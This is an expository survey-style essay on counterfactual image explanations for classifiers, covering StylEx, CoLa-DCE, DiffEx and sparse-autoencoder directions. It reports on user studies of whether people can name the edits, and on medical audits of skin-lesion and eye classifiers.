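Neither study compared looking at counterfactuals with looking at additional ordinary pictures. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* and found that the advantage of counterfactuals nearly disappeared.

The researchers used Two4Two, a set of artificial pictures of two abstract animals built from blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. They also made colour and block shape partly predictive of the animal, and left background and posture random. Because they could change any attribute on its own, they could measure how much each affected the trained classifier. An earlier paper, *Two4Two* (2021), had shown that such biases are hard to spot. Of 30 participants who saw only example pictures, 43% found a colour bias and 47% a rotation bias.

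The counterfactuals came from an invertible network, which can run backwards. The network φ turns a picture x into a list of features, and the logit is a weighted sum of those features with weights w. To make a counterfactual, the researchers add a multiple α of the weights to the features and run the network in reverse:

x̃ = φ⁻¹(φ(x) + αw)

This raises the logit by exactly α times the sum of the squared weights. The classifier itself generates the counterfactual here, so no second model can introduce changes.

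Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people online and analysed the answers of 192. One group saw rows of counterfactuals, and a second saw a grid of 50 ordinary pictures sorted by the classifier's logit. A third saw "concepts" that an algorithm had extracted from the network, shown as highlighted regions in example pictures. Participants in all three groups judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The second column of the table shows how often changing only the given attribute changed the label, and the other columns show the share of correct answers.

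| Attribute | Label changed | Counterfactuals | Picture grid | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 41.7% | 100% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 7.1% | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 3.9% | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 2.6% | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | about 3.5% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| Overall | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

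Counterfactuals and the plain grid did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.441). Counterfactuals helped participants find the leg position and the colour, but made them worse at judging the background. Participants shown the extracted concepts did worse than guessing, partly because they expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted completely and every time.

Participants who noticed the change in background colour were more likely to misjudge its relevance than those who did not. The counterfactuals shifted the background colour by only 0.045 on average, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour and 0.662 for the legs. In their written answers, 29 participants said that they saw no change and therefore correctly called the background irrelevant. Another 21 did see the change, and 12 of them wrongly concluded that the background mattered.

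The size of a visible change also does not reliably indicate which concept the classifier used. Block shape changed more than colour in the counterfactuals (0.624 against 0.440), although the classifier relied more on colour.

A single pair can also mislead by chance. Changing only the background altered the label almost as often as changing the block shape did, but the background's effect had no consistent direction. A linear fit between the change in the attribute and the change in the logit explained 31% of the variation for block shape and less than 1% for the background. People need many pairs to see this difference, and they have to accept that a relevant attribute can have exceptions. Most participants who expected every picture to fit their hypothesis failed to find the colour bias.

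Sixt and colleagues also gave participants the names of the five attributes. Users of a real classifier don't have such a list, so the study probably overstates how well people would do if they had to come up with the names themselves.

### Studies since 2025, and captions nobody checked

Letting users choose the edits might help, since they could turn the ball blue and see whether the classifier's prediction changes. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) tested a similar approach with 24 people and pictures of birds. Participants could select a different attribute, which changed both the picture and the explanation. The explanations were mock-ups, so the study provides evidence about how people use such a tool, but not about whether they would identify a real classifier's concepts.

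Other recent studies with experts do not test whether they can name the changes in their own words. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, three pathologists compared original and counterfactual tissue images and ticked features on a predefined checklist. In the user study for *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, seven ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to identify a generated retinal image shown with two real ones. This task measures realism, and even a perfectly realistic image can be hard to describe.

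More often, researchers caption their own examples. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* describes "brown color added to the zebra" and an Egyptian cat that has lost its spots and gained "a fluffy texture". These captions are sensible, but the researchers who wrote them knew the edit's target class. Someone who didn't know it might have written "fainter stripes" or "longer fur". Without asking other viewers, we don't know how much of the caption comes from the picture.

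Such checks are rare in explainable AI. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers in the field and found 128 with some form of human study, or 0.7%. They identified candidates by keywords, so they may have missed some, but they would have to have missed a great many for human studies to be common.

### Leaving the change unnamed

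One might therefore prefer to show people the images without naming the change. A picture of a cloudier lung doesn't commit anyone to "opacity", "contrast" or "shadow", and medical experts sometimes see a change they cannot describe. Zablocki and colleagues, who use captions, accept that captions may be less faithful than the images because text compresses what it describes. The prediction tasks also suggest that people can use what they see without naming it.

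I think this is a good reason to keep the images next to any caption, but not a good reason to omit captions. Viewers draw conclusions from pictures even without captions. The 12 people who thought the background mattered had seen a real change and misjudged it, and the researchers know this only because they asked. Even a wrong caption gives others a claim to check. If someone writes that the driving classifier relies on cars on the left, a colleague can test this by showing the classifier a road with a car only on the right.

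## Generators that change one attribute at a time

A caption is easier to write and check when the edit behind it changes only one attribute. StylEx, the method behind the cat with larger pupils, aims for such edits. Its developers train a generator to work with one classifier, then search the generator's internal settings for those that change the classifier's score. The settings are numbered but not named, so the developers also asked ordinary viewers what they saw changing.

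### Copying an image without losing what the classifier uses

StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates realistic pictures from random numbers. Such a GAN can't edit a particular photograph, so *Explaining in Style* adds an encoder, E, which compresses a photograph x into a list of numbers. The system attaches the classifier's output f(x) to this list. The generator converts the combined list into style coordinates, the numbers that control its successive layers, and produces x̂, a copy of the photograph.

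The encoder and the generator train together with the GAN's second network, while the classifier itself does not change. Training makes the sum of four terms small:

L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

L_adv is high when the copy looks unreal. L_reg comes from StyleGAN2 and discourages abrupt changes in the picture when the generator's input changes slightly. L_rec measures how much the copy differs from the original:

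L_rec = ‖x̂ − x‖₁ + LPIPS(x̂, x) + ‖E(x̂) − E(x)‖₁

The first part adds up the pixel differences between the two pictures, LPIPS compares their features from another network, and the last part compares the encoder's lists for them.

L_cls is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the classifier's outputs for the two pictures. If the classifier gives class i a probability of pᵢ for the original and p̂ᵢ for the copy, then

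L_cls = Σ p̂ᵢ ln(p̂ᵢ / pᵢ)

This term is zero when the classifier gives an image and its copy the same probability. Suppose the classifier gives a retinal photograph a 0.9 probability of disease. A copy with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.51 to the loss, and a copy with a probability of 0.1 adds 1.76.

Without this term, the generator could leave out a small spot on the retina, because a few pixels hardly affect the other terms. When the researchers trained a generator on retinas without the classifier, all its pictures came out as "healthy", so no edit could have shown what the classifier treats as disease.

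However, the KL term compares only the classifier's outputs, so the generator could also satisfy it by adding a faint pattern that viewers can't see, much like an adversarial example. A coordinate might then change both the pupils and the pattern.

### Searching for coordinates that move the score

After training, the AttFind algorithm searches for style coordinates that push pictures towards a chosen class, for example from "cat" to "dog". It raises and lowers each coordinate of each cat photograph separately, redraws the picture, records the change in the "dog" logit, and averages these changes over all the photographs. It ignores any coordinate whose average change is positive in both directions. From the rest, it selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase. It then sets aside every photograph whose "dog" logit rose by more than a threshold and repeats the search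 on the remaining photographs.

Here is an invented example with four cat photographs and a threshold of 1. The numbers are changes in the "dog" logit. For coordinates 1 to 3, the direction not listed lowers the average.

| Coordinate | Direction | Cat A | Cat B | Cat C | Cat D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | up | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
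| 3 | down | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | up | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | down | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Coordinate 4 has the largest average, but AttFind ignores it because moving it in either direction raises the logit. AttFind selects coordinate 1 and sets aside cats A and B. For cats C and D, coordinate 2 averages 0.3 and coordinate 3 averages 0.9, so AttFind selects coordinate 3 next.

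If the user asked for two attributes, the search ends here. The results omit coordinate 2, although it raised the logit by more than 1 for half the cats. If coordinate 1 enlarges the pupils and coordinate 2 lowers the ears, someone reading the results would learn nothing about the ears. Setting photographs aside keeps the list short and varied, but an attribute missing from the list may still matter to the classifier.

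Users can also examine a single photograph in two ways. The first ranks the coordinates by their separate effects on that photograph. For one face, the five that most affected the age classifier were not the five with the largest average effect. The second adds changes one at a time, always choosing the one that most helps to change the class, until the class changes. For one leaf, three changes with small individual effects together changed the classifier's label from "sick" to "healthy". Viewers can look at each of the three separately, whereas DiME and ACE show all their changes at once.

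### How many changes it takes

The researchers then tested how often changing up to ten attributes changed the class of 1,000 randomly chosen images. They compared StylEx with the same search on a generator trained without the classifier, and with an earlier method by Zongze Wu and colleagues. That method takes an ordinary StyleGAN2 and picks the coordinates whose values differ most between the classes.

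| Classifier | StylEx | Generator trained without the classifier | Wu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Retinas | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Including the classifier in training made almost no difference for faces, so an ordinary face generator apparently already varies the features these classifiers respond to. It mattered a great deal for retinas, where the signs of disease are small and a generator can easily leave them out.

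The result for cats and dogs is less encouraging. Changing the top ten attributes was not enough to turn three quarters of the pictures into the other class, though with 40 attributes the success rate rose to 94%. The paper explains this by the large visual differences between the two animals, which seems reasonable, but it means there are many more changes to name.

### What viewers called the changes

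Before asking people to name the changes, the researchers tested whether people could recognise them. Online workers watched two animations of the same coordinate changing, then chose which of two further animations showed that change. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the top six coordinates of each classifier, the workers were right 98.3% of the time for perceived age, 96% for perceived gender, 93.3% for cats and dogs and 91.6% for leaves.

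Workers also recognised Wu and colleagues' leaf attributes 91% of the time, although changing ten attributes altered the predicted class of only 14.6% of the images. People can therefore easily recognise a change that has little effect on the classifier.

In the naming test, a different group watched four animations of one coordinate and described the most prominent change in one to four words. The test covered the face classifiers and the cat-and-dog classifier, because non-experts know these subjects well. All but one of StylEx's coordinates had a word that appeared in every description, compared with fewer than half of Wu and colleagues' coordinates. Only two of StylEx's coordinates shared the same most common word, so viewers could usually tell the attributes apart.

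The supplement to *Explaining in Style* lists the answers for six coordinates, each from five or six people. All six viewers of one change mentioned glasses, but two thought the glasses had grown, one that they had shrunk and one that they had become narrower. All six viewers of another change mentioned eyebrows, which one called darker, two thinner and another thicker. Viewers variously said that a cat's ears had become longer or bigger, puffed up, moved or pricked up.

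The animations may be partly responsible. If they switched back and forth between two versions, as other animations in the supplement do, "bigger" and "smaller" would both be correct. But this doesn't explain why one person saw darker eyebrows and others saw a change in thickness.

In two of the six examples, viewers also did not all use the same word. One viewer described the cat's mouth as "Meow sound". For the cat's eyes, the researchers counted "eye" and "pupil" as the same word, although three people had written only "pupil" and two only "eye". Those who wrote "pupil" were split between size and shape, with answers such as "Pupil got bigger" and "Pupil shape".

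The replication study *[Re] Explaining in Style* (van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues, 2022) ran both tests with 30 people in each. Recognition was almost as good as in the original, at 94% for perceived gender and 97.8% for perceived age. In the naming test, however, no word appeared in every description of a change.

| Classifier | Most common word | Share of descriptions | Next most common words |
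|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | ear | 90% | right (6%), become (6%) |
| Cats and dogs | eye | 73% | pupil (16%), shape (10%) |
| Cats and dogs | mouth | 73% | open (30%), tongue (16%) |
| Faces | mustache | 93% | facial (7%), hair (7%) |
| Faces | eyebrow | 90% | thick (17%), brow (7%) |
| Faces | glass | 90% | size (13%), bigger (10%) |
| Faces | eye | 77% | color (47%), eyelash (13%) |
| Faces | mouth | 70% | open (40%), lip (10%) |
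| Faces | bright | 37% | skin (30%), light (27%) |
| Faces | tooth | 30% | lip (10%), disappear (7%) |

Group size probably explains some of the difference. If each viewer has a 90% chance of using a word, six viewers will all use it 53% of the time, but 30 viewers will all use it only 4% of the time. For words that about 70% of viewers use, even groups of five or six would rarely be unanimous, so the original study may have had clearer attributes, more lenient counting or some luck.

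According to van de Geijn and colleagues, most viewers used the same word for every change except skin colour, for which the most common word was "bright". In their figures, however, "tooth" did not reach a majority either. The skin change is probably what the StylEx researchers call "skin pigmentation", which comes first in their list for the age classifier. If so, the change with the largest average effect on perceived age was one of the hardest to name. The word matters because "brighter", unlike "less pigmented", suggests that better lighting would change the classifier's answer.

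### What a shared word leaves open

If many people describe a coordinate's effect with the same word, that is good evidence that the coordinate is coherent, meaning that it makes the same visible change in different pictures. Viewers would be unlikely to agree on a word if the coordinate enlarged one cat's pupils and shortened another's ears.

But most of the shared words name a part of the picture, such as the ears, mouth or eyebrows, which a good heatmap could have pointed to. Viewers agreed much less on which property of the part had changed. Even "color" for the eyes and "open" for the mouth appeared in fewer than half of the descriptions in the replication. The StylEx researchers list "eye circumference" and "eye shape" as separate attributes of cats and dogs, which the word "eye" does not distinguish.

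A stricter test would give the description to someone who has not seen the animations. In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) studied groups of images that neural networks had formed without labels. They distinguished learnability, how well people can extend a group after seeing a few examples, from describability, whether a short text can replace the examples. StylEx's recognition test resembles a test of learnability. To test describability, one group of people could write the descriptions and another could use them to pick out the right animation. The description "ears" might be enough if only one coordinate affects the ears, but not if one coordinate lengthens them and another lowers them.

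The naming test also did not involve the classifier. AttFind shows that changing the coordinate moves the score, but this may alter more of the image than the viewer's word describes. Viewers were asked for only the most prominent change, so one who noticed glasses and faint wrinkles would probably have written "glasses". The wrinkles could still have caused most of the change in the age score. *TACE* (2024), which proposes an alternative for tumours, reports a side effect of this kind in medical images, where StylEx often changes the shape of the organ.

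Someone could test whether the glasses matter by photographing the same people with and without them, much as Jeanneret and colleagues did with red make-up on the cheeks.

### Steering by the classifier's own channels

*CoLa-DCE* (Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid, 2024) guides a diffusion model using channels in the classifier, whereas StylEx uses coordinates of the generator. Each layer of an image classifier contains many channels, which respond to different patterns, and CoLa-DCE treats each channel as one concept.

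CoLa-DCE takes its target class from the reference image that is most similar to the input in the classifier's internal representation but has a different label. It then selects the k channels of one layer that most strongly affect the probability of that class. While the diffusion model removes noise, CoLa-DCE sets the gradient to zero for all other channels so that they can't guide the edit. It can also confine each selected channel to the area where its gradient is large, which would keep changes to a hen's comb near the head.

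With CoLa-DCE limited to 20 channels, 82% to 85% of the pictures received the target class, depending on the classifier. The same diffusion method without the restriction succeeded in 92% to 96% of cases. With one network, ten channels were enough for more than 75%. Although CoLa-DCE used fewer concepts than the unrestricted method, its total pixel change was about 12% larger for two of the three networks.

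Users see patches, taken from other pictures, that the selected channel responds to, and a map of where the concept applies, but the method does not name the concept. In one example, the classifier had mistaken a brambling for a junco, another small bird. Motzkus and colleagues write that the picture lacked an orange chest, a slightly different feather pattern and a grey-blue head. They wrote these descriptions themselves and did not ask other people to describe the patches.

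AttFind and CoLa-DCE both select what to change by its effect on the classifier's output, but CoLa-DCE selects channels in the classifier itself. In a check on two networks, the importance of the selected channels changed far more between the original and edited pictures than that of randomly chosen channels. The changes are harder to name with CoLa-DCE because all 20 concepts can change in the same picture, whereas StylEx can show one coordinate at a time.

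CoLa-DCE also lifts the restriction for the last 50 diffusion steps and uses the classifier's full gradient. Motzkus and colleagues report that this makes the classification more accurate without changing the visible content. Some edits may therefore succeed only because of fine details outside the selected concepts, which the patches and maps would not show.

### Unlabelled directions in diffusion models

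The computation needed for training has limited the use of StylEx. Its developers told van de Geijn and colleagues that training took about a week on eight graphics processors, and each new kind of image or new classifier requires new training. The developers could not release the training code because it depended on internal Google software. Using the published model, van de Geijn and colleagues reproduced the top attributes for perceived age. When they tried to train a small version on handwritten digits, training was unstable, and they ran out of time before they could test whether including the classifier in training helps. Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, also object that people have to label StylEx's attributes by hand.

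Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues (2025), in *DiffEx*, apply the same recipe to a diffusion model. Another method called DiffEx, from *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024), starts with written attributes instead. Like StylEx, Bourou and colleagues' version uses an encoder, gives the classifier's output to the generator and includes the KL term. But a diffusion model has no ready-made style coordinates, so they train small networks, each of which shifts the encoder's output z along its own latent direction:

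z′ = z + α · m(z) / ‖m(z)‖

Here m(z) is the direction the small network outputs, and α sets the size of the step. Training rewards each network for affecting different images in similar ways and for having a different effect from the other networks. A ranking procedure similar to AttFind then selects the directions that change the classifier's score.

On faces, one of the directions shortened the hair and moved the score towards "male", while another added lipstick and moved it towards "female". Finding changes before naming them can help because a fixed list of attributes may leave out one that matters. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) scored StyleGAN edits with the attribute list from CelebA, a set of labelled face photographs, and notes that the list is inadequate for a gender classifier because it does not include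 hair length.

The results on microscope images were mixed. For breast cancer cells treated with a toxic drug, Bourou and colleagues found three visually distinct directions. One left a single nucleus and no surrounding cytoplasm. Another removed most of the cytoplasm but kept several nuclei. The third combined two changes, moving the nuclei closer together and weakening the red colour channel.

In a second set of cells, the drug scatters a structure called the Golgi apparatus, and all the directions showed this same change. Bourou and colleagues suspect that the pictures, which had only two colour channels, contained too little information. Or the classifier may have relied only on this attribute. In either case, training the directions to be different was not enough to make them look different to people. The researchers already knew what the drugs do and described the changes themselves,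 so the study doesn't show what an uninformed viewer would have called them.

Other methods find directions with less training. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) needs only a single image to find a direction that changes a classifier's decision across an entire dataset, without access to the classifier's internals. Such a direction can change the class but may be hard to name. When Bourou and colleagues tried this approach on faces, it changed several attributes together, while their own method mainly shortened the hair. *DifCluE* (2025) looks for clusters within a class and produces a separate counterfactual for each, so users see several ways to reach the same class.

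### Dictionaries of directions

Researchers can also reuse a dictionary of directions from a large, general-purpose image model instead of training a generator for each classifier. They often build the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs the model's internal representation of each image by combining a few directions at a time from a large set. These directions are not necessarily meaningful to people, so *CASL* (2026) adds supervision with human concepts when using sparse autoencoders to edit images in diffusion models.

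Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, use a dictionary of 6,144 directions for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. To change one concept, they move the image's representation z along one direction v:

z′ = z + (c′ − c)v

The number c measures how strongly the direction is present in the image, and c′ is the highest or lowest value in a set of real images. A diffusion model then turns z′ back into an image. The same dictionary and diffusion model can be used for many classifiers.

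To find the relevant directions, the method first approximates the classifier with a weighted sum of the dictionary's coefficients, using a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. If the approximation predicts that moving along one of the remaining directions will change an image's class, the method generates the edited image and runs the real classifier on it. The edit counts only if the real classifier's prediction changes and the intended coefficient has risen or fallen as intended.

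The last check makes a large difference. In a test with fireboats and lifeboats, the researchers used training photographs chosen to make the classifier rely on water jets. The approximation predicted 444 class changes for the water-jet direction, and 92 of them passed the check. For a direction automatically named "hertfordshire", only 4 of 309 passed.

Automatic names were also misleading for a classifier that separates railway freight cars from passenger cars. The direction with the most confirmed class changes was named "bin", but its edits changed the body of the car. Another direction, "tracks", changed the picture to a central view along receding rails, often without any railway car. The classifier labelled this empty track a freight car. Someone who read only the name "tracks" might guess that any visible rails would have the same effect.

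Bender and colleagues treat the edited pictures as a way to correct such names. However, the first author judged the directions in these railway and boat experiments, and the team lists a blinded study with other viewers as future work. The check on the coefficient also can't show whether people would recognise a meaning in the direction. The team reports that several directions passed the check even though their names were too unclear to be useful.

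Changing one coefficient did not always change only one visible attribute either. The edits for "tracks" often rearranged the whole scene. Bender and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that this happens because the railway photographs vary much more than centred face portraits. StylEx's experiments mostly used images with a consistent layout, such as faces, leaves and retinas. Opening the mouth can be the same edit in almost every portrait of a cat, but a direction that adds rails to one railway photograph may have to remove the train from another.

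## Medical experts who put the changes into words

Bender and colleagues had to judge their railway edits themselves, as researchers who develop these methods often do. For medical images, doctors are an obvious alternative. A layperson may see a darker mole where a dermatologist sees an atypical pigment network (an irregular mesh of brown lines), and other doctors know what to look for from the dermatologist's description.

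Two teams have asked doctors to describe such changes on a larger scale. In one study, two dermatologists worked separately, without knowing which version of a picture the classifier had labelled malignant. In the other, a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists discussed the changes.

### Five classifiers for skin lesions

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five classifiers that separate benign from malignant skin lesions. A journal published the study later that year as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. DeepDerm reproduces an academic classifier that became known for performing about as well as dermatologists. ModelDerm is also academic, and a later version is approved for use in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer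 Detection (SSCD) are smartphone apps. The researchers trained the fifth, SIIM-ISIC, as a smaller imitation of the winner of a 2020 competition.

They tested all five on melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, and on harmless growths that resemble it. Half the experiment used dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and half used clinical images from ordinary cameras. None of the five performed satisfactorily on another set of photographs that their developers could not have used for training, so there was good reason to find out what the classifiers had learned.

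The generator was a GAN that the researchers trained alongside the classifier. It receives a photograph x and a setting c from 0 to 9, where 0 asks for a picture with a probability of malignancy below 0.1 and 9 for one of at least 0.9. Training rewards realistic pictures that receive the requested output, and it also requires the edit to be reversible:

G(G(x, c′), c) ≈ x

Here c is the setting that matches the original photograph, and c′ is any other setting. If G makes a mole look malignant and is then given the altered image with c, it should return roughly the original photograph. This makes G less likely to discard details such as hair.

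The researchers also changed how the GAN's second network assesses realism. In the earlier method, it compared generated "malignant" pictures only with real ones that the classifier considered malignant. If many of those contained ruler markings, the generator might add a ruler to make its picture look real, even if the classifier ignored rulers. In the new method, the second network compares generated pictures with all the real ones, which removes this pressure to add rulers. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that every attribute that differs between the two versions of an image matters to the classifier. That seems too strong, because entanglement is still possible, as they acknowledge for skin tone and lighting.

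The dermatologists compared a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each photograph, both made by the generator. This avoids a problem with OCTET, where rebuilding the photograph already introduced scattered changes. If the generator smooths the skin in every picture, both versions are equally smooth, so nobody will report smoothness as a difference.

Both versions had to fall on the correct side of the classifier's threshold, and both dermatologists had to judge them free of obvious artefacts. A photograph stayed in the study only if it passed for all five classifiers. Of 889 clinical images, 92 remained, and the researchers added 100 dermoscopic ones. The results therefore apply to photographs that all five generators could edit cleanly. If a classifier relies on something that the generators draw badly, this screening may have removed the pictures that would have shown it.

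### From typed answers to a ranking

The two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, saw the pairs from all five classifiers mixed together in random order. For each pair, they first chose the picture more likely to show a melanoma. They then typed any attribute that differed and recorded the direction of the difference, for example that the attribute appeared only in picture A or was stronger in A than in B.

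After each dermatologist had described 100 pairs, the researchers pooled the answers and grouped those with the same meaning to make a list of attributes. "Skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines", for example, both became "prominence of skin grooves". For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could select attributes from this list or type new ones.

For each classifier, attribute and direction, the researchers then calculated a score:

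score = (1 / (E · N)) Σₑ Σᵢ sₑᵢ

E is the number of dermatologists, N is the number of pairs, and sₑᵢ is 1 if dermatologist e recorded that attribute in that direction for pair i, and 0 otherwise. If one of two dermatologists notes a darker lesion in the malignant version of 60 out of 100 pairs and the other does so in 40, the score is 0.5. An attribute counted as malignant for a classifier if its malignant score was more than twice its benign score, and as benign if its benign score was more than twice its malignant score. An attribute with scores of 0.3 and 0.2 counted as neither. The researchers ranked the attributes separately for each classifier and added up the ranks to find the top ten for each kind of picture.

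The score measures how often dermatologists noticed an attribute, not how much the attribute affects the classifier. The score also depends on how many photographs the attribute could appear in, how readily the generator changes it and how easy it is to see. DeGrave and colleagues point out that experts may miss a subtle change that strongly affects the prediction.

### The same attribute in opposite directions

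The dermatologists noted darker pigmentation of the lesion in most pairs, and it ranked first among the attributes for every classifier and both kinds of picture. The table shows how this and some other attributes affected the classifiers.

| Attribute | Direction |
|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant |
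| Darker background skin (clinical images) | Malignant for all five |
| Pinker background skin (dermoscopic images) | Benign for DeepDerm, malignant for Scanoma |
| Brown spots on the background skin | Benign or malignant, depending on the classifier |
| Hair | Usually benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in clinical ones |
| More prominent skin grooves | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm, rarely noted for the others |

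Dermatologists use the colour of a lesion in much the same way as most of the classifiers did. ModelDerm was an exception, plausibly because its developers had trained it only on clinical images. The researchers found no dermatological literature establishing background skin features, such as hair or pinkness, as common signs of melanoma.

Naming an attribute without saying which way it changes the result can be close to useless. Background colour affects the results of both DeepDerm and Scanoma, but a user who takes pinker photographs would get more benign results from one and more malignant results from the other.

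Hair also counted toward melanoma in some images and against it in others. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a classifier might learn to associate hair with cancer if its training set happened to contain many melanomas on hairy skin. This would fit some of the clinical images. In the dermoscopic images, hair usually counted as a sign of a benign lesion, which would require a training set that happened to contain many benign lesions on hairy skin.

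In one case, medical vocabulary also suggested an explanation that a lay description would not have. ModelDerm had labelled a melanoma as benign, and its "malignant" version of the picture was lighter, redder and less hairy. The dermatologists thought the redness resembled the "strawberry pattern" of facial actinic keratosis, a different, premalignant condition. If they are right, ModelDerm was responding to signs of the wrong disease, though one picture is not enough to establish this.

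### Recolouring 20,260 images

To check a name, the researchers wanted to change one attribute and nothing else. They knew of no reliable way to do this for most attributes, such as an atypical pigment network. Colour is much easier, because a program can shift it by a known amount.

They converted all 20,260 dermoscopic images to a colour system that stores lightness separately from two colour coordinates, u* and v*. The program left the lightness alone and moved the other two:

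(u*, v*) → (u* + 20 cos θ, v* + 20 sin θ)

The angle θ determines the tint, and the researchers chose the distance of 20 by eye to make the change visible but still plausible. Making images pinker shifted DeepDerm's predictions toward benign and Scanoma's toward malignant, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. This is strong evidence for the direction of the effect, because the program changed the colors without using the classifiers or the generators.

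The experiment also shows that the scores do not rank attributes by their effect. The dermatologists noted a pinker background most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but recolouring changed DeepDerm's output the most, lowering it by 0.17.

The test also suggests that "colour balance" is a better name than "pinker skin". The dermatologists had recorded "pinker" as an attribute of the background skin, but the program tinted the whole picture, including the lesion. DeGrave and colleagues interpret the attribute as a change in lighting or colour balance, and the recolouring closely resembles the white balance correction in a digital camera. A doctor who read "pinker skin" would think of inflammation or complexion, while "colour balance" would lead a developer to check the cameras. The test can't, however, exclude an additional effect of the skin alone.

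### Skin tone or lighting

The researchers could not settle on a name for another attribute, darker background skin. In some pictures the darkening surrounded the lesion, effectively enlarging it, and in others it deepened a shadow. It often covered all the visible skin. It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin.

A photograph of skin can be darker because the person has darker skin, the room was dim, or the camera used a shorter exposure. The pixels may look much the same in all three cases, and a generator trained on photographs with all these causes may combine them in one edit. A dermatologist looking at the result can describe it as darker but cannot tell which cause it represents.

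If the classifier responds to skin tone, it is more likely to report cancer in people with darker skin, whereas better photographs might help if it responds to lighting. DeGrave and colleagues consider both possibilities worrying because they are not fully separate. Manufacturers have often designed cameras to reproduce light skin well, so a classifier that is sensitive to exposure may still treat people with dark skin differently. Researchers could measure the effect of lighting separately from skin tone by photographing the same people under several kinds of lighting.

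### A panel for eyes and chest X-rays

Lang, Traynis and Liu (2023) wrote in *Explaining counterfactual images*, a commentary on the audit, that physicians' expertise makes it easier to audit medical classifiers. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2024), a study they had also worked on, used such expertise differently. It applied StylEx, which changes one coordinate of a generator at a time, to eight prediction tasks. Three used photographs of the retina (smoking, high blood pressure and sex), three used photographs of the front of the eye (cataract, high blood sugar and low haemoglobin), and two used chest X-rays (abnormality and race).

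The companion paper *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (2024) describes a panel of nine: two clinicians, a user experience researcher, two social scientists and the StylEx developers. The organisers also considered including social workers, genetic epidemiologists and others, but decided this project did not need them.

According to the supplement to the preprint by Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), panellists saw five animated examples of each attribute, together with the changes in the classifier's prediction. The clinicians first described what they saw. The social scientists then read these notes and added their own. Everyone reviewed all the notes separately before meeting to discuss them. The organisers did not force a consensus, but the panel generally reached one.

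This table shows some of the results.

| Prediction | Change that raised its probability | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Cloudy spokes reaching further into the lens | Known sign |
| Smoker | Wider veins in the retina | Known association, hard to separate from heart disease |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Larger left side of the heart | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Less prominent blood vessels on the white of the eye | Known sign of anaemia |
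| Low haemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Probably a confounder |
| High blood sugar | Paler edge of the eyelid | Possible new sign |
| Male sex | More visible blood vessels behind the retina | Unexplained, and contrary to earlier research |

The known signs served as a check on the method. Doctors already look for the spokes when they diagnose cataract, so a sound method should find them too.

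The description of the eyeliner change became more precise as more people looked at it. The engineers first wrote "eye makeup". A medical expert suggested that the classifier was using makeup to infer sex, since women have lower haemoglobin levels on average. The wider panel then observed that only black eyeliner was changing, in thickness and density, and the social scientists asked whether the result would hold for other colours or for darker skin. Testing this would be useful because the classifier might respond to any dark line along the lashes.

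Some evidence supported the explanation based on sex. The researchers had also trained the classifier to predict sex and age, and the eyeliner attribute was also associated with a higher predicted probability that the patient was female. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in an article about the study, stress that the method does not establish causality. This warning applies to the patients, since eyeliner does not lower haemoglobin, but the edits do show that changing the attribute changes the classifier's output.

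The paler eyelid is the most interesting of the new hypotheses. The panel suggested it might reflect disease of the meibomian glands, which lie along the edge of the eyelid and cause trouble more often in people with diabetes. The panel listed other possible causes too, including irritants and make-up, and called for further research. The classifier for high blood sugar was also one of the weakest in the study. Given one patient with high blood sugar and one without, it would score the first higher about 70% of the time.

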